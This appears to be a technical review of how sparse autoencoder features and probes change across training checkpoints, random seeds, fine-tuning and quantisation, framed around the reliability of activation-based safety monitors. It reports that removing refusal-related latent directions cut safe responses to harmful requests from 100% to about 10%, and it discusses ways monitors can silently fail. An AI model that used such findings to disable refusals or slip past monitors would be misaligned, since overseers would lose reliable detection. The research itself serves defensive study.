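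A feature can keep responding to the same inputs while its direction changes. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on successive checkpoints of Pythia-410M, starting each SAE from the previous one so that each latent could be followed across checkpoints. They labelled a sample of latents by the texts that activated them most, and measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its final direction. This similarity rose towards 1 over training, but a latent's direction often kept changing after its meaning had stabilised, and fully settled only late in the run. Starting each SAE from the previous one should make directions look more stable than they are, so this drift is probably real.

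In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate SAE at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched latents across checkpoints by how strongly their firing correlated. Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. They then selected about 50 latents per model with long, stable histories. At step 1,000, these latents' firing patterns already correlated highly with their final ones, but their directions were barely more similar to the final ones than random directions. Replacing the latents' directions in the final Pythia-160M SAEs with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the latents altogether (0.90).

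These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers chose latents for their stable firing, so some of the early stability comes from that selection. Two SAEs trained separately on the same checkpoint can also learn different directions, and each SAE here was trained on only about 256,000 activations, compared with 800 million tokens for the crosscoders. Still, the chained and separate SAEs have quite different biases and show the same order, so it's fairly credible that firing patterns settle before directions do.

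There is a simple argument for why the drift should be gradual. Xu and colleagues note that if the gradient's length is at most $G$, and a change in the weights moves the activation by at most $L$ times the size of that change, then one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1}\rVert \le \eta L G.$$

Training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, which tightens the bound. But the bound covers only a single step of plain gradient descent. Language models generally train with Adam, and over 100,000 steps, small changes in a consistent direction can add up to a large rotation.

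### Applying early probes to later checkpoints

For a monitor, the useful measure of late drift is the accuracy a probe loses as the model keeps training. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested this with probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They wanted a faster way to track a model's abilities during training. On Olmo 3 7B, evaluating a checkpoint took about 3 minutes with a probe and 47 minutes with generated answers.

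The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. The model answered each question eight times, and the probe was trained to predict the share of correct answers using only activations from the question, before the model began to answer. AUROC, averaged over the six benchmarks, measures how well the probe's predictions rank held-out questions that the model gets right at least half the time above the others.

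The probe isn't linear. It is a small transformer that runs alongside the model and takes in the activations of all 32 layers. If $H^{(k)}$ contains the model's activations at layer $k$ and $Z^{(k)}$ the probe's, then

$$Z^{(k)} = \text{Decoder}^{(k)}\big(Z^{(k-1)} + W^{(k)}_{\text{proj}}H^{(k)}\big),$$

where training fits both the projection $W^{(k)}_{\text{proj}}$ and the probe's own transformer layer. The prediction comes from the last token of the final layer. On the step-800k checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.789, while linear probes on all the layers, with their predictions averaged, reached only 0.581. The experiment therefore can't reveal much about how well linear probes transfer, because these barely worked in the first place.

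Liu and colleagues froze each probe and applied it to later checkpoints of the same run. The table gives some of the results for two open models, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus-8B.

| Model | Probe trained at step | AUROC at that step | AUROC at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 200k | 0.7639 | 0.7513 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 800k | 0.7890 | 0.7731 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1,400k | 0.7709 | 0.7780 |
| Apertus-8B | 400k | 0.7812 | 0.7425 |
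| Apertus-8B | 1,194k | 0.7442 | 0.7500 |
| Apertus-8B | 2,627k (last) | 0.7859 | 0.7859 |

On the last checkpoint of Apertus-8B, the probe from step 400k does 0.043 worse than a probe trained on that checkpoint. Olmo 3 7B has no probe trained on its last checkpoint, but the one from step 1,400k comes close, and the 200k probe does 0.027 worse than that one. So a probe fitted about a seventh of the way through training keeps roughly 85% to 90% of a late probe's advantage over guessing. The results have no error bars, and one of the six test sets has only 64 problems, so differences of about 0.01 probably mean little.

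Some losses are larger than the averages. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the 200k probe scores 0.676 on the last Olmo checkpoint, compared with 0.756 for the 1,200k probe. The predicted values also degrade more than the ranking. On the last Apertus checkpoint, the 400k probe's mean squared error is 0.138, 26% higher than the 0.109 of the probe trained on that checkpoint.

A probe could also do well by detecting which questions are hard, without tracking what a particular checkpoint can do, because questions that are hard for an early checkpoint are often still hard for a later one. An experiment by Liu and colleagues points this way, although they present it as a test of robustness. They added random noise to the weights of the 800k checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B, which lowered its average score from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe still ranked questions well, with its AUROC staying at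 0.76, but its average prediction fell only from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third of the real drop.

A probe of the same design given only the question's text would show how much of the AUROC comes from question difficulty. It would also help to score the frozen probe separately on questions that the early checkpoint fails and the late one solves.

### A property of the architecture or of the run

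Liu and colleagues infer from the transfer results that the mapping from activations to correctness is an "invariant property" of the architecture and doesn't depend on specific weights. Taken literally, this can't be right, because if you rotated the residual stream of the last Olmo checkpoint and adjusted the weights to compensate, the architecture and all the answers would stay the same, but the frozen probe should do little better than guessing.

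A weaker version of the claim is that training this architecture tends to produce the same mapping every time. The experiment can't test that either, because later checkpoints in a run inherit their coordinates from earlier ones. If Olmo and Apertus develop on a schedule similar to Pythia's, steps 200k and 400k come long after the rapid early changes, and a frozen probe should transfer fairly well between them even if the mapping is specific to that run.

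Other evidence from Olmo is also consistent with post-trained models inheriting their coordinates from pretraining. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine similarity between probe directions fitted before and after post-training of 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model, far higher than unrelated directions would have.

Liu and colleagues support their interpretation with a second type of probe, which learns a LoRA correction to the model's weights. Its AUROC on Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.674 at step 200k to 0.568 at the last checkpoint. They argue that this correction becomes obsolete as the weights change, whereas the activations evolve more smoothly. They may well be right, but activations would also change smoothly within one run if each checkpoint inherited its coordinates from the one before.

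Applying the same frozen probe to a model trained from a second seed would test whether the architecture fixes the mapping or the probe depends on inherited coordinates. If the architecture fixes the mapping, the AUROC should stay near 0.75. If the probe depends on inherited coordinates, the AUROC should fall to about 0.5, but a new probe fitted on the second model should do about as well as the original did on its own model. A probe that mostly detects difficulty would fail in the same way, because it also relies on activations.

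The obstacle is finding a suitable pair of models. The PolyPythias are probably too small for most of these benchmarks, so the test would need easier questions or a second pretraining run at 7 billion parameters. Rotating an existing checkpoint takes much less compute, but it would only confirm that the probe depends on coordinates. It would not show whether two seeds learn the same mapping once their coordinates match.

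## Sparse autoencoder features under different seeds

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model activations with different random seeds learn partly different dictionaries. Published figures for the share of latents that two such dictionaries have in common range from under 2% to over 90%, depending on how researchers train the SAEs and what they count as a match.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

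For an activation $x$, an SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a list $z$ of latent strengths, none of them negative. The decoder adds up the latents' directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, weighted by these strengths. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha\,S(z),$$

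where $S$ penalises codes with many active latents. Dictionaries usually have many more latents than the activation has dimensions, so without some pressure towards sparsity there would be endless ways to reconstruct $x$ perfectly. The common designs apply that pressure differently:

- ReLU SAEs set negative strengths to zero and use the sum of the strengths as the penalty. An SAE could evade this penalty by shrinking all strengths and lengthening all directions, so training fixes each direction's length at 1.
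- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest strengths for each token and set the rest to zero, with no penalty. BatchTopK SAEs do the same across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and zero any strength below it.

The seed used to train a sparse autoencoder sets its initial encoder and decoder weights. The loss has many local minima, and the initial weights influence which one training reaches.

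### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the latents is arbitrary, as it is for hidden neurons. Researchers therefore compare the decoder directions by cosine similarity and look for pairs. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose SAEs A and B have two latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

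The algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 because their total cosine similarity, 0.95 + 0.25, is higher than the 0.30 + 0.85 from the opposite pairing. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, only A1 has a counterpart. A simpler rule gives each latent its best match and allows repeats, so A1 and A2 both match B1.

The threshold of 0.7 allows the two directions to be up to 46 degrees apart, which is still much closer than chance. In 768 dimensions, the highest cosine between a random direction and 16,384 others is only about 0.14. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, chose 0.7 after adding latents from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. Latents whose highest cosine with the smaller SAE's latents was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction by adding information it lacked, while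 those above 0.7 tended to worsen it by duplicating information it already had. For SAEs on Gemma 2 they used 0.4, so the right threshold seems to depend on the model.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M, using different seeds but the same data in the same order. They matched latents between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

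They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data much better than one that keeps falling. Some of these "orphan" latents have clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent matched to it in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated.

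Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which fits earlier results on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose report that earlier studies, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that ReLU SAEs from different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents. But Braun and colleagues found that features weren't robust to the seed when they trained SAEs only to preserve the model's outputs, without reconstructing its activations.

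*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active per token. For each latent of one SAE, it counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that mean. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs (the "stable" latents), and 8% to 10% reappeared in at most 5% (the "unstable" ones). More training helped up to a point, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

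The design of the SAE also made a large difference. Explained variance below is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

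ReLU SAEs are very stable across seeds but reconstruct less well. JumpReLU looks like a decent compromise, with about a third as many unstable latents as the comparable TopK SAE and nearly the same explained variance.

### Why the figures differ

The 42% and 0.75 figures measure different things. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder vectors to match too, whereas the GPT-2 experiment compared only decoder directions. This difference probably has a large effect on the results. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both criteria to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the stricter criterion. By contrast, allowing repeated matches made little difference on GPT-2, giving almost the same set of matched latents as the Hungarian algorithm.

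The experiments also used different models, and one trained on a feed-forward output while the other trained on the residual stream. Dictionary size may contribute to the difference in results, since Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were twice as large, but its effect varies by model and layer. In the GPT-2 study, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Training length should have narrowed the difference, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for GPT-2. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so it's unclear how much each explains.

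Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Unlike the figures above, this is the average cosine similarity over all pairs matched by the Hungarian algorithm, with no threshold. They tuned each design's settings to maximise this average, so 0.80 is closer to what careful training can achieve than to the consistency of a typical SAE. In their experiments, TopK SAEs were more consistent than ReLU SAEs, the reverse of what both seed studies found. One likely reason is that their ReLU SAEs had many latents that almost never fired, which lowered the average.

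### What the unstable latents do

The GPT-2 researchers tested how much unstable latents matter by masking them, or setting their strengths to zero. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers masked four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, choosing both at random. They then measured the explained variance of the masked reconstruction and how feeding it back into GPT-2 changed the model's next-token loss.

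Masking the unstable latents changed both measures only slightly, while masking the smaller number of stable latents did much more damage. Since $4 \times 0.18\%$ is more than 0.44%, the comparison, if anything, favored the unstable latents. These results are good evidence that a typical unstable latent contributes little to GPT-2's average performance.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different patterns in text. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it. Among reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of those for unstable latents and 32.0% of those for stable ones. Typical unstable latents respond to words that start with "Tro" or contain "cran", while typical stable latents respond to reflexive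 pronouns or the phrase "no longer".

### One plane, two sets of axes

A latent can fail to reappear because the second SAE did not capture the information, or because it represented the same information with different directions. In the simplest example of the second case, part of a model's activation always lies in one plane and is equally likely to point in any direction within it.

SAE A covers the plane with three latents, at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. SAE B also uses three, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Strengths can't be negative, but each SAE can still reach every point of the plane exactly with at most two active latents. An activation of length 1 at 30 degrees, for instance, has these codes:

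| SAE | Latent | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.155 |
| A | 120° | 0.577 |
| B | 60° | 1.155 |
| B | 300° | 0.577 |

B is A rotated by 60 degrees, and the data look the same after any rotation, so the two SAEs have the same loss. Which one training finds depends only on the seed. Yet the highest cosine between a latent of A and a latent of B is $\cos 60° = 0.5$, so no latents count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though the two dictionaries span the same plane.

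The ambiguity disappears if the data have preferred directions. If nearly all activations lay at exactly 0, 120 or 240 degrees, A would need one latent for each where B needs two, so sparsity would favour A from any seed. Song and colleagues use a theorem from dictionary learning that makes this precise. Suppose that every activation really is a combination of at most $k$ directions, that the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, and that no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents give the same activation. With enough varied data, the dictionary is then unique up to the order and scaling of its latents. Three directions in one plane violate the last condition for $k=2$, because any two of them already span the plane. (The theorem allows negative strengths.)

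The theorem guarantees little for language models. With 16,384 latents and $k=64$, the dataset it specifies as sufficient has about $10^{363}$ activations, and it assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. But much less data can be enough. In a synthetic test with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97.

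*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* includes a test on deliberately ambiguous synthetic data. The data combined 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 were generic and 20 lay in a shared plane. The generic directions reappeared in nearly every SAE, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane itself.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of other SAEs almost as well as for its own. A linear classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked nearly as well on an SAE from another seed. So the same region of activation space tends to be unstable across seeds.

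But this region has many more dimensions than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 60% to 65% of GPT-2's width of 768, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance, so the classifier result is probably more convincing. The researchers acknowledge that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable latent.

### Remedies and what they cost

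The most direct remedy for unstable latents is to pool several SAEs. On GPT-2, the researchers merged the dictionaries of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance rates, and tuned the result on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE had almost the same explained variance as an ordinary one and fewer unstable latents. Its latents were slightly easier to explain (0.850 against 0.818) but somewhat less selective in their effect on individual concepts (0.090 against 0.107). The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to obtain one. Some latents became less reproducible during tuning, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

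*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) instead requires each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres of the activations, plus a small correction. On DINOv2, a vision model, the average cosine between matched latents from different runs rose from 0.542 for a TopK SAE to 0.927, while explained variance fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. In the paper's pseudocode, each dictionary starts as a copy of the first cluster centres, so some of this stability may come from a shared starting point. The method may transfer poorly to language models, since the GPT-2 researchers tried it on text and couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

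Ordering an SAE's latents removes the freedom to shuffle them. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE so that its first latent reconstructs as much as possible by itself, then its first two, and so on. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the order agreed well between seeds, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The early latents were more stable than the main comparison method's, but this advantage reversed somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and training took more compute.

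Wang and colleagues also found that SAEs ended up much more alike when they started from the same weights, even if they were trained on different text. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that every SAE in it started from the same seed, so similarities between its SAEs may overstate how reproducible their features are.

Jedryszek and Crook tried penalising large weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, this raised the share of living latents that met the strict definition across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active latents per token, it left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the rise in their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would achieve much of the same effect, though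 they didn't test this.

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report consistency, ideally broken down by how often latents fire, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They don't propose a new kind of SAE. Measuring consistency takes a few extra training runs and wouldn't make any dictionary more stable by itself, but it would make claims about individual latents much easier to judge.

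### Real features or one useful decomposition

Some researchers hope that SAEs can find the features a model actually uses. Song and colleagues accept that the instability comes from fundamental limits of learning such large dictionaries, but argue that a suitable SAE design and careful training can make features highly consistent. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs trained on a model with random weights had a much smaller share of stable latents, which gives some support to the idea that stable latents reflect something about the model. A language model could still write high-scoring explanations for many of the random model's latents, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a latent is real, and reproducibility is a better test.

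Paulo and Belrose instead regard an SAE's features as a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space. Leask and colleagues support this view with an argument that doesn't depend on seeds. They argue that a definitive set of features would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They found that larger SAEs contain latents with no counterpart in smaller ones, such as one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Larger SAEs also merge features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, a small SAE can learn six latents and use two of them to represent a blue square. A large SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one, which the sparsity rule rewards. Leask and colleagues found real latents like this, including one for Einstein that decomposes into parts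 such as "scientist" and "Germany". They recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task.

Reproducibility can't settle this disagreement, because SAEs might learn "blue square" under every seed if the dictionary is large enough. A latent that recurs across seeds is a dependable product of that model, SAE design and dictionary size, but it may not be a basic unit of the model's computation. The second view therefore seems better supported overall. But for many practical purposes, it's enough that a latent recurs and behaves as labeled.

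### Rare latents and monitors

For a monitor, the worrying pattern is that rare latents are usually less reproducible. Song and colleagues broke down the similarity between matched latents in their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often the latents fire:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine with the matched latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
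| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since Paulo and Belrose found that many orphan latents fire more often than latents shared by all nine SAEs.

A latent can matter for safety even if it has little effect on the average loss. Suppose a latent fires on two tokens per million, and masking it raises the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss rises by 0.000006, which no masking experiment would detect. If the latent responds to requests for help with a weapon, those two tokens may be the ones a safety monitor needs to catch.

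A monitor built on a single rare latent may therefore depend on the autoencoder's training seed, and reconstruction and average loss wouldn't reveal this. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested latents for harmful requests, and the unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly respond to spelling. The remedies may make such a monitor worse, because pooling discards the least reproducible latents and ordering improves the early latents at the expense of the later ones.

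A team that wants to use a particular latent could train five more SAEs with different seeds and look for it in each. A latent that reappears in only 5% of SAEs has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in at least three of the five, while one that reappears in 95% would almost certainly do so. These extra SAEs also give a baseline for comparing dictionaries before and after fine-tuning, because some latents would differ even if the model hadn't changed.

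If the latent doesn't recur, the information may still be recoverable. In the plane example, anything a linear probe can read from the activation is also a weighted sum of B's latent strengths, so a probe on several latents can recover a property that no single latent represents. A probe on the raw activations doesn't require choosing a dictionary, and Jedryszek and Crook cite a large comparison in which SAE-based probes had no consistent advantage over strong methods that use raw activations. Either kind of probe needs labelled examples of the rare behaviour, which may be the hardest part to obtain.

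## Feature dictionaries and clusters applied to a changed model

A frozen SAE trained on the original model often reconstructs a fine-tuned model's activations nearly as well as an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model. But its latents may fire on different inputs than before, so their old labels need checking. Clusters have the same problem, and can also differ between two runs on the same model.

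### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, then applied each to the other model. They replaced a middle layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the next-token loss rose. If $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the normal loss and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with those activations set to zero, then

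$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The chat version of Mistral-7B has a loss of 1.70 normally, 10.37 when the activations are zeroed, and 1.80 when they are replaced with reconstructions from the base model's SAE. The SAE therefore recovers 8.57 of the 8.67 increase in loss caused by zeroing, or 98.85%.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
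|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | base model | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat model | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base model | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat model | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | base model | 25.32% | −1,499% |

Loss recovered is measured against zeroing a whole layer, which is so destructive that most SAEs look nearly perfect by comparison. Explained variance shows a clearer gap on Mistral and Qwen. On Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE fails completely, with a squared error about 16 times the variance of the activations. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between that model's base and chat weights.

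The figures also leave out a few tokens with extremely large activations, mostly the marker that starts each text. These are less than 1% of tokens, but including them lowers the base SAE's explained variance on the Qwen chat model from 59% to −160%. A short round of fine-tuning fixed this. On Mistral, fine-tuning on 5 million tokens brought the base SAE to 65.4% explained variance, compared with 69.4% for an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. The researchers didn't check whether the fine-tuned SAE's latents were still as interpretable.

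These are early results on one layer per model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families at three depths each. Running the base SAEs on chat text instead of web text, still using the base model's activations, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added another 2% to 3%, so most of the total increase of 7% to 8% came from the change of text. The base SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. That gap may be an underestimate, because the chat SAEs had a quarter as much training data.

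A simplified model helps explain why moderate drift costs so little. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, consider a linear autoencoder, which keeps only the activation's components along $k$ orthogonal directions. Let $P_0$ be the projection onto the best $k$ directions for the old model, $P_t$ the same for the new one, and $\Sigma_t$ the covariance of the new activations. Keeping the old directions adds an error of

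$$S = \text{tr}\big[(P_t-P_0)\Sigma_t\big] \ge 0.$$

Suppose there are two directions with variances 9 and 1, and the autoencoder keeps only the larger. If that direction rotates by an angle $\theta$ while the autoencoder stays fixed, the error increases by $8\sin^2\theta$. A rotation of 10 degrees lowers explained variance from 90% to 87.6%, and a rotation of 30 degrees lowers it to 70%.

### Feature drift

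Galichin and colleagues use "feature drift" to mean changes in when and how strongly existing features fire. They argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses the base model's features in this way instead of creating new ones.

To test this, they ran the same web text through each base model and its chat version and kept the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer). On these tokens, the base SAE's squared error in reconstructing the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the SAE captured some of what had changed. But of the 100 latents active per token in each model, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 (the number active in both, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5).

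Some of this turnover is unsurprising because the researchers selected tokens with dissimilar activations, and these SAEs keep only the 100 strongest latents. A small change can push a latent across that cutoff without changing what it responds to. Comparing this overlap with the overlap after a random change of the same size would give a better idea of how much of the turnover is systematic.

Their experiment on refusals is more worrying for monitoring. For Gemma 2 2B, they ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more each fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 latents. They then combined the latents in each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal in the chat model. Removing the combination of latents selected on the chat model cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests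 from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one selected on the base model cut it only to about 70%.

So if a team had chosen 64 latents on the base model to detect harmful requests, most of them would no longer be among the best on the chat model. Part of the difference may come from the prompt format, because the chat model's prompts used its usual chat template and the base model's used a plain newline. A latent can also drop out of the top 64 and still be useful.

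The claim that fine-tuning adds few new features is harder to establish with this method. A frozen dictionary can only describe new activations using its old directions, so a new feature would appear as a mixture of old latents or as reconstruction error. Galichin and colleagues also cite work that used crosscoders, which learn from both models at once, and found features specific to chat models, including some for tool use and apologies.

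Reading every change in a latent as a change in what the model represents has a similar problem. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the original model's SAEs to versions of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on four tasks, and treats any change in latent outputs as a real change in representation because the SAE is fixed. Fixing the SAE rules out changes in the SAE itself, but rotating the residual stream would also change the latent outputs, even if the model's content and answers stayed the same.

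### Good reconstruction doesn't validate a label

Reconstruction error compares an activation with its reconstruction and takes no account of the text that produced the activation. Suppose an SAE has one latent for medical text and one for legal text, and an update swaps the two directions in the model:

| Text | Old activation | New activation | Latent that fires on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
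| medical | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | "legal" |
| legal | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | "medical" |

The frozen SAE reconstructs every activation exactly, both before and after the model changes. Loss recovered is also 100%, because the later layers receive the same activations as they would without the SAE. But both labels are now wrong, and detecting this requires running labelled texts through the new model and checking which latents fire.

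Fine-tuning the SAE on the new model doesn't necessarily help, because different dictionaries can span the same space, like the two SAEs that covered one plane. Gupte and colleagues point out that rotating a linear autoencoder's directions within their space doesn't change the reconstruction. A probe on all the latents can compensate for the rotation, but information that was in one latent may now be spread over several.

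They observed this in Pythia-160M. They trained the model over five generations, each time only on text written by the previous generation, and compared it with a control trained on the same amount of real text. The frozen SAE's reconstruction got worse relative to the control with each generation. Fine-tuning the SAE reversed most of this decline, and probes on all its latents then worked about as well as in the control. But probes limited to the best one, two or five latents still performed worse than in the control.

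On Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning mostly repaired these small probes as well, so the loss isn't inevitable. The frozen SAE's reconstruction degraded little at layer 5 but a lot at layer 19. This training was also unusually harmful, and by the end Pythia's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) was 2.13 times the control's. Each experiment used only one training seed.

The SAE with lower reconstruction error can be the worse choice for a downstream task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than those for base models, but were far worse at detecting machine-generated text.

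### Latents after quantisation

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same 500,000 tokens through Gemma 2 2B at full precision and with rounded weights, applied the same frozen SAE to both, and computed each latent's correlation between the two runs. A latent counts as "surviving" if its correlation is above 0.9 and as damaged if it is below 0.5.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Latents that survive | Damaged latents |
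|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 8 bits, almost every latent fires as before. At 6 bits, perplexity has barely changed, but nearly half the latents fall below the survival threshold, though most of these are degraded rather than lost. Only 5% of the quarter with the weakest peak activations survive at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the strongest.

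The test set-up may partly explain the apparent improvement at 7 bits, because the full-precision model's perplexity was surprisingly high, at 459 in this test and 46 in a second test with longer contexts. Duan used simple rounding, and more careful methods might preserve more latents at 4 bits.

These figures cover only latents that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, which excludes rare latents that a safety monitor might depend on. They also use correlation, which ignores scale. If a latent's activation strengths all halved, it would count as perfectly preserved, but a monitor with an alarm threshold set on the old strengths could miss most of its firings.

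### What researchers cluster, and why the results vary

Researchers can cluster activations, as with the 12 clusters of reasoning sentences from gpt-oss-20b, SAE latents with similar directions, or behaviours. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) clustered behaviours using OLMo 2 7B checkpoints from before and after preference tuning. For each prompt, the researchers ran both checkpoints' responses through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted one response's average activation from the other's. They compared these differences with similar ones from the training data and clustered the similarities. Two of the clusters contained harmful requests that the model refused before the tuning and complied with afterwards. Because all the activations came from one checkpoint, the method avoided the problem of coordinates changing between checkpoints.

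The most common algorithm is k-means. It represents each cluster by a centre, or centroid, and tries to minimise the average squared distance between each point and its nearest centroid,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\lVert x_i-c_k\rVert^2.$$

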